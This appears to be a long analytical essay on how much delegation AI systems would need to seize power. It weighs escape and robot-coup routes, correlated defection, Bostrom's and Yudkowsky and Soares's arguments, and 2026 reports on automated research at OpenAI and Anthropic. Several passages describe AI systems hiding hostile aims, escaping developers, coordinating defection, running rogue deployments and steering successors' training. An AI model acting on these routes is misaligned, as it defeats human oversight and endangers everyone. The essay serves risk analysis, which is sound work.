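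Even with human help, a large number of AIs would need time to gain power. If a trading firm suddenly received a million new employees, its managers would have to work out what each of them should do and who should check their work. A new machine needs a factory and a new drug needs trials, however many researchers worked on the design. Software has fewer of these delays, so a large AI workforce would probably be useful there first.

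Karnofsky's main scenario avoids these problems through delegation. He expects people to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly giving them direct control of many robots and weapons. The systems would still need a place to operate that humans couldn't shut down, and he thinks a large enough population of them would find a way to get one. Because people deploy most of the systems in this scenario and give them most of their access and control, it supports the claim that human-level AI would need wide delegation.

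### If people delegate very little

Karnofsky also considered a world in which people are cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available computing power. He thought this world could be more dangerous in many ways, even though low delegation ought to make it safer.

The danger comes from the computers that could be running human-level AI but aren't. Shulman has compared them to dry tinder. In the cautious world, a system that escaped its operators would have little competition for computers and paid work, unlike in a world full of AI systems. It could copy itself, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

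Suppose, for illustration, that escaped copies could double their number every month. One copy would become more than 250 million in 28 months, and a thousand copies would reach that number in 18. Because starting with a thousand times as many copies saves only ten months, keeping the initial delegation small would give little protection if such growth could continue unnoticed. It might not continue for long. Each copy would earn less as more of them competed for the same work, and growth would stop when they ran out of computers or someone found them.

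Even 300 million hidden copies with the abilities of office workers would be far from ruling the world, because they would control little of importance. No AI system in the cautious world runs an army or a power grid. People could also switch off a suspicious data centre with little disruption, because few institutions would depend on the AI systems in it. They would first have to know which one to switch off, though, and a group of copies that looked like an ordinary customer could be hard to find.

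Karnofsky's complication therefore shows that large numbers of human-level AIs can make up for some delegation, but not that they could take over with almost no delegation. Being cautious about deploying AI would help more if people also guarded the idle computers.

### Five routes to takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described several routes to takeover in a 2025 interview that require very different amounts of capability and delegation. He didn't classify them this way himself, so some of the entries below are inferences from what he said.

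| Route | Capability presupposed | Delegation presupposed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman technology | Far above human level in research and engineering | Computing power and research work inside an AI company |
| Superhuman persuasion | Far above human level in strategy and manipulation | Contact with people |
| Escape, then an independent industrial base | Possibly human level, but fast and extremely well coordinated | Access to computers inside an AI company, with most of the rest acquired |
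| Humans hand over everything | Enough to hide hostile aims for a long time | Almost everything, including industry and armies |
| Sudden robot coup | Not far above human level | Large robot armies under AI control |

Human-level systems by definition lack the abilities needed for superhuman technology and persuasion. Greenblatt isn't sure that strong enough persuasion is possible at all.

The handover and the robot coup fit the common argument well. Greenblatt thinks the handover may be the most plausible route. In it, the AI systems behave well, cure diseases and build up industry, while misleading the people who check whether they are safe. They don't have to fight until their advantage is overwhelming, and perhaps not even then.

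In the robot coup, rival countries build robot armies because they fear each other's. People may believe they can switch the robots off, but Greenblatt points out that such a switch is awkward to design. It has to work from a distance, and the AI must not be able to tamper with it or block its signal. The robots could also attack while people still thought the human army was stronger.

The escape route counts against the common argument that roughly human-level AI would need wide delegation. In this scenario, an AI system escapes its developer's control, secures enough industry to keep itself running without the rest of humanity, and then attacks. Greenblatt thinks this could in principle be possible for systems that are merely fast, human-level and very well coordinated. They wouldn't need an army or a large role in the economy beforehand.

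Few people want to attempt such a takeover, and those who do would have to recruit others who might talk or change their minds. That risk grows with every recruit. AI systems might be able to rely on copies of themselves, and might be more careful about security. If so, their advantage over people would come more from coordination than from intelligence.

The hardest part is maintaining the industrial base. An AI system would need robots or human helpers to keep power stations and chip factories working without human society. Greenblatt was unsure how many robots there would be and how much force it would take to deal with survivors.

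How much delegation this route needs depends on where the robots come from. If people have already built millions of them and put AI systems in charge, the route relies on a lot of delegation, though perhaps not military delegation. If the escaped system has to build the robots itself, it must carry out a huge industrial project at human-level ability without anyone stopping it. The route needs less delegation than a robot coup, but it is harder than it looks in the table. Greenblatt called it possible in principle, and a stronger claim seems hard to support.

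### Would the systems act together?

Both the escape and the coup need many AI systems on the same side. Critics argue that people who talk about "the AI" seizing power overlook this problem. The US armed forces could physically overthrow the government, but they would first have to agree to do it, keep the plan secret and act at the same time. A billion copies of a model might have similar difficulties. Companies train different models and adapt them for different customers. Even two copies of one model might each care only about their own reward.

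In Christiano's heavily automated world, a single AI system that misbehaves would also have little chance of succeeding, because other systems would oppose it or report it to humans. Ngo, commenting on the 2019 post, suggested that the most influential systems would have the strongest incentive to prevent a catastrophe because they had the most to lose. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which humanity might not recover from but nobody spends much time worrying about.

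If the objection is right, adding up everything people have delegated to AI exaggerates the danger. Suppose AI systems run 40% of a country's decisive capacity. If eight unrelated systems run 5% each, a hostile one starts with control of 5% and faces seven others. If a single model runs all of it, one flaw could turn the whole 40% against the country.

Shared weights are the simplest reason to expect the second case. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Copies with the same weights will tend to react to the same situation in the same way, including a situation in which a revolt looks likely to succeed. This doesn't guarantee that they would help each other, because copies that each want resources for themselves would have conflicting goals. But even those copies might cooperate in a takeover if none of them could succeed alone.

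Models from different companies have different weights but may share much of their training. A reader asked Karnofsky why AI systems would cooperate, since even small differences in goals might break up an alliance between systems that relentlessly pursued their own goals. Karnofsky said there was no clear answer, but he thought there was a reasonably high chance that they would cooperate, because developers who use very similar methods may produce systems that resemble each other more than they resemble people.

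Christiano further replies that the systems only need to respond to the same signal, not share a goal. In his account, a world full of AI systems that would like to take over has two stable states. In one, every system behaves because it expects the others to stop it if it doesn't. In the other, every system defects because it expects the others to defect.

A little algebra shows how the world could jump between these states. Let G be what a system gains by joining a takeover that succeeds, and L what it loses by joining one that fails, both compared with staying loyal. If p is the chance of success, the system gains on average by joining when pG > (1 − p)L, or

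p > L/(G + L).

If failure would be four times as bad for an AI system as success would be good, the system should join a takeover attempt only when the chance of success is above 80%. While the chance is 10%, it will behave perfectly. A war or a disaster that weakens human control raises the chance for all the systems at once, so systems that have behaved well for years could change sides in the same week. Good behaviour while takeover is impossible is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave once it became possible.

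Defection can also spread. As some systems defect, success looks more likely to the rest, and Christiano notes that systems might deliberately tell each other that the time has come. Sociologists have modelled riots in a similar way. If the first of ten systems defects unprompted, the second waits for one defector, the third for two, and so on, all ten will defect. If the second system waits for two defectors, only the first will defect. Variety among AI systems can therefore protect people, but only if it leaves gaps like this one, where no system is willing to defect second. Ten identical systems that each wait for three others will never start by themselves, but they also give no warning, and a shock that persuades one to defect will persuade them all.

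History offers some support for the idea that defectors don't need a firm agreement. Replying to Ngo under the 2019 post, the AI risk writer Wei Dai pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time. Ngo replied that he thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries. Few human organisations are nearly as powerful as a country, so this again suggests that human-level AI would need a great deal of delegation.

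The warlords also fought each other for years. AI systems wouldn't have to agree about what to do after a takeover, because humanity would still have lost the world if they divided it among themselves. But their quarrels could give humans allies. In the same discussion, Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. That would be a catastrophe, but part of humanity would still have a state and an army.

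AI overseers are useful only if they don't seek influence themselves. Christiano argues that once AI systems become too sophisticated for people to check, other AI systems will have to check them, and training may have made the checkers seek influence too. He also warns that training systems not to repeat each small misdeed developers discover could backfire. The systems may learn to be honest, or they may learn that a misdeed has to be big enough to succeed, and he doesn't know which is more likely.

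None of these replies shows that AI systems would act together, but they make it unsafe to assume that having separate owners is enough to prevent it. The risk is greatest where copies of one model fill many important roles and supervise each other. It is much smaller where the overseers were trained differently and people can still judge their work.

Human-level AI might therefore be able to win without already running much of the economy and the armed forces. Large numbers of copies and unusually good coordination could replace some of that delegation, and Greenblatt's escape route might replace most of it if the systems could also secure enough robots or human helpers. Systems without a large edge in skill would still probably need some other large advantage, which they would have to start with or acquire without being stopped. The easiest way for them to get it is for people to give it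 to them.

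## Why a superintelligence might need very little delegation

Banks, security teams and armies have a fair chance of resisting AI systems of roughly human ability, because their staff are about as able as the systems. Their staff would be less able than a superintelligence, so it might take most of what people would have to give human-level systems. How much it could take depends on whether it could get factories, electricity and time as easily as money and passwords.

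### Bostrom's scenario

Bostrom makes his version of the argument in the chapter on cognitive superpowers in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six abilities that would help a machine gain power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom counts such an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

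That is a very high standard. A system that hacks better than any human team would not meet it, because it would have to outdo every team and all their software combined. Meeting it would settle most of the argument, since it is hard to see how the rest of the world could keep up with a machine that can out-invent it. But invention usually takes laboratories as well as ideas, so a machine in one building might think better than everyone else combined and still invent less.

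Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and the resulting intelligence explosion makes it strongly superintelligent and gives it any superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, working out a long-term plan, hiding its aims so that its programmers won't shut it down, and escaping their control if it needs to. In the last phase it is strong enough to pursue its goals openly.

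The system's makers give it little more than computers, electricity and the job of improving itself, and it may not need all six superpowers at the start. Readers discussing the chapter in the same reading group pointed out that a system with one superpower could use it to gain the others. A system that was superhuman only at persuasion could get human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking could steal the money to pay those researchers.

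Bostrom supports the link between intelligence and power by comparing humans with other animals. Slightly better mental faculties let humans pass on culture, which let them dominate the planet. One reader objected that this may show the value of storing and sharing information more than that of general intelligence. A brilliant person who grew up alone in a forest would not dominate anything. The objection is weaker for an AI system, which learns from much of what people have written and can share what it learns with its copies. It is stronger for unwritten knowledge, which factories rely on heavily.

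Bostrom also limits his conclusion to a superintelligence that has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures arranged in advance. The conclusion therefore might not hold if other AI systems had similar ability.

### From a foothold to power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, defend a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument that it could do this rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

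The least controversial premise is that an internet connection is enough to affect the physical world. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They also note that when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot model that flattered its users, so many users demanded it back that OpenAI's researchers were surprised, although the model had not been trying to recruit anyone.

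However, the users who asked a company to restore a chatbot thought their request was harmless. Helping a machine after the police have explained what it is doing would be much harder. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book, Jakub Kraus adds that cheap language models could continuously scan an AI system's memories, emails and posts for signs of malice, which would make secret recruitment harder.

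The next premise is that a superintelligence could use its contact with the world to get money and access to computers, by working for pay, trading or stealing. The objection is that some attempts fail, and some failures expose the attacker. If a defence stops 93% of attacks, an attacker who can try 50 times without consequences has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who is caught after a single failure has only a 7% chance. A superintelligence would presumably fail less often, but it would have to keep its aims secret, so its success would still depend partly on how many times it could fail before being caught.

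A superintelligence would also need allies who do what it wants. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, objects in his newsletter *Understanding AI* that having a good idea doesn't give someone control over what other people build from it. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early on that an atomic bomb might be possible, but he couldn't build one by himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs.

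Szilard wasn't trying to keep control of the weapon, and he had no superhuman talent for politics. People who expect a superintelligence to do better sometimes cite Stalin, who became a dictator with ordinary human intelligence. But Stalin was already General Secretary of the ruling party, and he spent years making and breaking alliances. His career shows how far a patient person can get when starting from a strong position, which fits the case for wide delegation better.

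*Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire to argue that a small force doesn't need overwhelming physical resources if it has better strategy and coordination. A few hundred Spaniards captured the emperor and took apart the command structure that held millions of people together. They also arrived during a civil war, after disease had already weakened the population, and their strategy had caused neither. The conquest shows that a small foothold can be enough in a divided society, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence alone would be enough in a healthy one.

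The most important premise is that a superintelligence could invent technology that makes up for its lack of physical resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of cavalrymen from 1825 facing a modern army. The main objection to the argument is that this comparison assumes the army brings its weapons. A modern officer who arrived in 1825 with only knowledge would first have to build an industry to make them.

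Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the path. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that their story about Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world, is not a prediction, and that many other paths lead to the same end. Having many paths makes success more likely. With ten independent paths, each with a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. But if every path also depends on solving the same industrial problem, and the chance of solving it is 30%, the overall chance falls to about 27%, and adding more paths can never raise it above 30%. Their argument is therefore much stronger if the paths don't all share the same physical obstacle.

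### Factories, energy, experiments and time

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that thinking faster doesn't speed everything up equally. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times as fast. Even with instant travel, the trip would take an hour because of the time spent in the shop.

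The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose an invention takes people ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast does the thinking in about eight hours, but the invention still takes a year. To finish within a month, the AI would also have to cut the testing time from a year to under a month. The dispute is therefore about how much intelligence can reduce the physical part of the work.

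Yudkowsky and Soares think greater intelligence can greatly reduce the need for slow experiments. A superintelligence might find the answer in old data or a simulation. It might run many rough tests at once instead of one careful one, or use its first experiments to build faster equipment. It could also design a machine that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers do something similar when failure is expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares report that GPS satellites carried two clock programs, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

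Their historical examples are less convincing. They point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after better methods allowed researchers to map most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that clever people can remove bottlenecks, but the project was planned to take 15 years, so the better methods saved only about 13% of the time.

Einstein's theory is a better example of thought replacing experiment. It correctly described a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Because earlier astronomers had already measured that orbit, physicists had good reason to believe the theory before it was tested during an eclipse in 1919. A superintelligence could learn far more from existing records than people do, but it couldn't learn things that the records don't contain. Its advantage would probably be greatest in software and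 mathematics, where it can check its work by computation, and smaller where success depends on something like how an untested material wears after a year of use.

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of the supplement, argues that once a computer can do something at all, it can soon do it quickly and in large volumes. This is often true of thinking, because software is easy to copy, but it isn't true of mining copper.

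Machines about the size of living cells, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, would reduce a superintelligence's need for delegation more than any other technology. Algae are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and some can double their numbers in less than a day. If a machine could do the same and also build other things on instruction, one gram of such machines could become a million tonnes after 40 doublings, provided they didn't run out of materials or sunlight. A system with this technology would have little use for humanity's factories and supply chains.

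The algae show that such machines are physically possible, but not how long it would take to design new ones or to control them well enough to produce computers and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution is a slow and clumsy designer, so an intelligent one could do far better. That seems likely in the long run. But they accept that some physical tests would be necessary, and elsewhere in the supplement they call the exact technologies in their story speculative. Kraus finds it plausible that their methods would speed up research a lot, but doubts that self-copying factories would be easy to invent, especially for a system that is only moderately superhuman.

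Some people who expect superintelligence soon don't rely on such machines. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, said that a superintelligence would at some point be held back by its inability to affect the physical world directly. He expects it to then put its resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, for example by converting car factories. That would be extraordinarily fast, but people own the car factories, so the system would have to persuade, trick or force them to cooperate, unless they willingly delegated the work to it.

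### Three floors

An AI system attempting a takeover needs resources to start, to defeat resistance and to keep running afterwards. Each of these requires its own minimum of physical resources. Arguments about a superintelligence in a box usually concern the first, while arguments about power stations and chip factories usually concern the last.

A superintelligence seems to need very little delegation to start a takeover. It needs hardware, electricity and some way for its output to reach people or machines, and every AI company gives its products at least that much. Even Yudkowsky and Soares's story gives its AI, Sable, more than this minimum. As Kraus describes it, Sable has hundreds of corporate customers who use it uncritically, and its makers do no real safety testing before releasing it.

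The minimum needed to defeat resistance is harder to judge, because it depends on how much people resist. In the contest model above, AI systems that are 99 times as effective as humans need 1% of decisive capacity. If they also disable 90% of human capacity by surprise, they need about 0.1%. That is roughly Kenya's share of world output, and far more than a single data centre. A superintelligence that started in one building would have to acquire nearly all of that capacity. It could need much less if people never united against it, or if it took control of institutions and left them running, as Pizarro did.

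Causing destruction could be easier than taking over. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises the possibility that highly destructive ideas are available to minds only slightly better than ours. A system that used such an idea, much like one with authority over a nuclear arsenal, could cause a catastrophe but might not be able to take over.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could survive without humans after a takeover. Cotra counts them as self-sufficient if they could keep their power plants working, repair their machines, mine raw materials, make new chips and keep increasing in number even if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

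Cotra and Lee disagree much less about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. He expects the last part of this dependence to be hard to eliminate because the remaining jobs are so scattered. A machine may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there to do the other 1%. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

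Robots could eventually do these jobs. Cotra says manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects poor software limits them more than poor bodies do. If so, a superintelligence could make existing robots far more useful very quickly, but there still wouldn't be many of them. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take ten years to pass ten million a year. Lee doubts the bodies are good enough. Human hands have very fine control and many touch sensors. A human body can also work for decades, so a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use as a replacement.

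Lee also suspects that AI systems would lack some of the knowledge they need. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things like which settings stop one particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. The first reply depends on companies having already automated the industry, which is delegation, so only the second relies on intelligence alone.

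A takeover doesn't require self-sufficiency, though. AI systems could seize power and keep people at work, as human conquerors have usually done. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes every important decision and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI that needs 1,000 workers might manage by bribing or threatening them, but one that needs 30 million has to govern a country.

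Depending on human workers also limits how a superintelligence could fight. While it needs them, it can't safely kill them, starve them or wreck the electricity grid it shares with them, so it would probably have to take over quietly or wait until it no longer needed them.

### How little hardware would be enough to rebuild?

People who think the survival floor is low reply that an AI wouldn't have to keep the modern economy going. It could let most of it collapse and rebuild later. In an online debate about fast takeovers, a defender of this view asked whether an AI could survive in an extreme case. Every human dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, which runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots.

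The defender thought the AI could collect chips from houses and data centres, and that each chip with a solar panel would support another copy. The robots could repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips can last decades, so the AI would have plenty of time. The defender also thought the AI could make chips by a method simpler than today's but so slow that no company would use it, and compensate by building an enormous number of machines.

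A critic replied that chips, robots and power stations all depend on supply chains that people maintain. The critic argued that without workers, the grid would fail within days and generators would break down within weeks or months, so the AI would run out of power long before it could build anything. The critic guessed that an AI that hadn't first automated the economy might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to make robots on its own.

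The defender pointed out that the AI in the example wasn't connected to the grid. The critic had missed this and accepted that an AI off the grid could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. This concession means that a grid failure doesn't by itself make survival impossible, and that the minimum surviving hardware could be very small.

But the AI's survival still depends on how long rebuilding takes. If panels and chips last about 30 years and rebuilding takes ten, the AI survives. If rebuilding takes 300, its hardware wears out first, unless spare parts in storage last much longer than parts in use. Nobody has shown which estimate is closer to the truth. A population of AIs that grows by collecting scrap will also need to make something as difficult as a chip from raw materials to keep growing after the scrap runs out.

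The example makes two further assumptions that favour the AI. One is that a single chip can run a mind as good as von Neumann's. The critic expected the first such systems to need far more computing power, in which case a few solar panels would not support even one. The other assumption is that nobody is left to interfere. A robot collecting solar panels from roofs would be an easy target for any surviving group with a rifle. The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to think that an AI could survive with very little after it has won, but it does not show how much the AI would need to win.

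### Evidence on persuasion and hacking

No superintelligence exists to test, but current AI systems and human hackers provide some evidence of how much access skill can gain. A superintelligence could presumably do more where they succeed, and it might also succeed where they fail, so their failures are less informative than their successes.

Language models have already caused people to gather in person. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares mention models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Neither case needed a robot, which supports the premise that text alone can get people to act in the physical world.

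But turning up at an event involves little effort or risk, so these cases don't show that an AI could get people to hand over passwords, or to keep helping once they suspected something. The parade also came about by accident, so it isn't evidence that the model could have drawn a crowd on purpose. Still, an AI seeking access might need to persuade only a few well-placed people.

In the debate about rebuilding industry, the defender thought that a superintelligence could break into almost every computer in the world within days or weeks, because even the most skilled human hacking groups usually can't keep each other out. The critic thought that defence is easier than attack, largely because an AI caught in the act would face serious consequences.

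Both could be right, because a system that broke into thousands of networks might find each one easy to enter and still be detected in one of them. The record of human hackers supports the premise that skill brings access, but it doesn't show how long an AI could keep that access once people started looking for it.

This evidence makes the digital half of the argument plausible, though it is far from proof. The physical half has less support, because in none of these cases did an AI gain control of a factory, keep a power station working or build a chip. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest of the path. An AI might eventually get from stolen passwords to working factories, but the dispute is about how quickly it could do so and how much resistance it could overcome.

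### How low the threshold could fall

The delegation threshold can't fall to zero. An AI system can't acquire anything before it runs, so its makers must at least provide a computer and electricity. Someone must also let its output affect the world, even if only by reading its answers. If a superintelligence could quickly invent technology that replaces supply chains, it might need nothing more. A threshold that low would offer no practical protection, because anyone who used the system would already have passed it.

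If no such technology arrives quickly, a superintelligence would need human industry for years. It might still succeed without much delegation at the start, by doing useful work and hiding its aims while people built robots and put it in charge of them. Because those people would not understand what they were handing over, this would count as acquired access, and the initial threshold would still be small. But the system would have to keep up the deception for years, which would give people time to notice, and for much of that time it would still depend on them for electricity.

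## Deep delegation inside AI companies

An AI company could let its AI systems do most of its research while the rest of society delegated very little to AI. The systems would design, train and test their successors, but no army, bank or power grid would depend on them. Under the argument about human-level AI, these systems seem fairly safe because they control so little of society. The argument about superintelligence doesn't apply to them yet, but they might be building a superintelligent successor.

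### Why AI research is an unusual thing to delegate

In money terms, this delegation is tiny. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than 0.1% of world output, and research accounts for only part of what the company spends.

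Delegating AI research to an AI system gives it little control outside the company, unlike delegating the operation of a port. The effect on capability could be much larger, because the system's work can produce a more capable system, which would need less delegation for a takeover.

The contest model above shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI systems run 2% of decisive capacity and are four times as effective as people at using it. They would need to run 20% to take over. The company's research agents then produce a successor that is 99 times as effective as people, and customers install it as an ordinary upgrade. The threshold falls to 1%, half of what the systems already run, although nobody outside the company has given AI any new tasks. The fall would be smaller if capability and delegation were strong complements.

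Automated research could also make correlated defection more likely. If the same few systems train the models that later fill jobs across the economy, any flaw they introduce could end up in all of those models.

Delegation inside AI companies might reduce delegation elsewhere. In his 2025 interview, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power for customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. He speculated that once AI could do the research, a company might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, which would leave almost nothing for customers. He thought automation in the wider economy might go into reverse, though he didn't expect it to. Someone who watched only the wider economy would then see delegation level off just as delegation inside AI companies became more dangerous.

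Outsiders also can't see much of what happens in these companies. A port that replaced its staff with machines could hardly hide it, but an AI company can hand research to AI without changing anything its customers notice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges this problem. Anthropic has started to publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up much, apart from one jump. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

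### How much of the research AI does

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

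The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The agents may have improved less than these numbers suggest, because researchers also changed what they delegated. People stop giving an agent tasks they have learned it is bad at, which raises the success rate even if the agent stays the same. Agents also still needed help with longer work. According to the September figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

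Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Their success at checking training runs is a little uncomfortable, because a new model could pick up bad aims during training and a company would want a trustworthy observer there.

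In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, the average had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent that makes no progress all day still adds a full day, but it does show how hard supervision has become. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing this work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday.

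OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. People therefore keep formal control of research, but some real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, may already be moving to the agents, because a researcher who has no time to examine a proposal will often just approve it.

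Companies are also coming to rely on this delegation. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up to have the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads Anthropic's share-sale documents as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

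### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They then compared the rate at which Anthropic's models have improved on a combined benchmark index since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

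Anthropic's recent rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1.7. METR's 80% figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done over the same year without AI. Research with vague goals may also be speeding up less than the well-specified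 tasks in benchmarks.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it would not have settled the matter.

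In an earlier episode, Anthropic's public risk report in August gave outsiders only an upper bound on the effect of AI on its research, a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate only just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

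Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate deserves some caution because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the public evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

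At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this announcement on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its research, not on the performance of its existing models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the announcement was about where the research is heading rather than about Mythos 5.2 alone.

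Taking a company's expectations into account makes sense if research is accelerating, because proof might come too late. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

### What misaligned systems could do inside a company

Greenblatt describes what might go wrong if AI systems with hostile aims did nearly all of a company's work. Too much would happen too quickly for people to follow. The systems might run what he calls a rogue deployment, in which they use some of the company's computers, unmonitored, for their own purposes. They might secretly influence training so that their successors served them instead of the company. They might even mislead people about basic facts, such as which code had run.

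None of this requires any role outside the company, but it does require the systems to evade the company's own checks.

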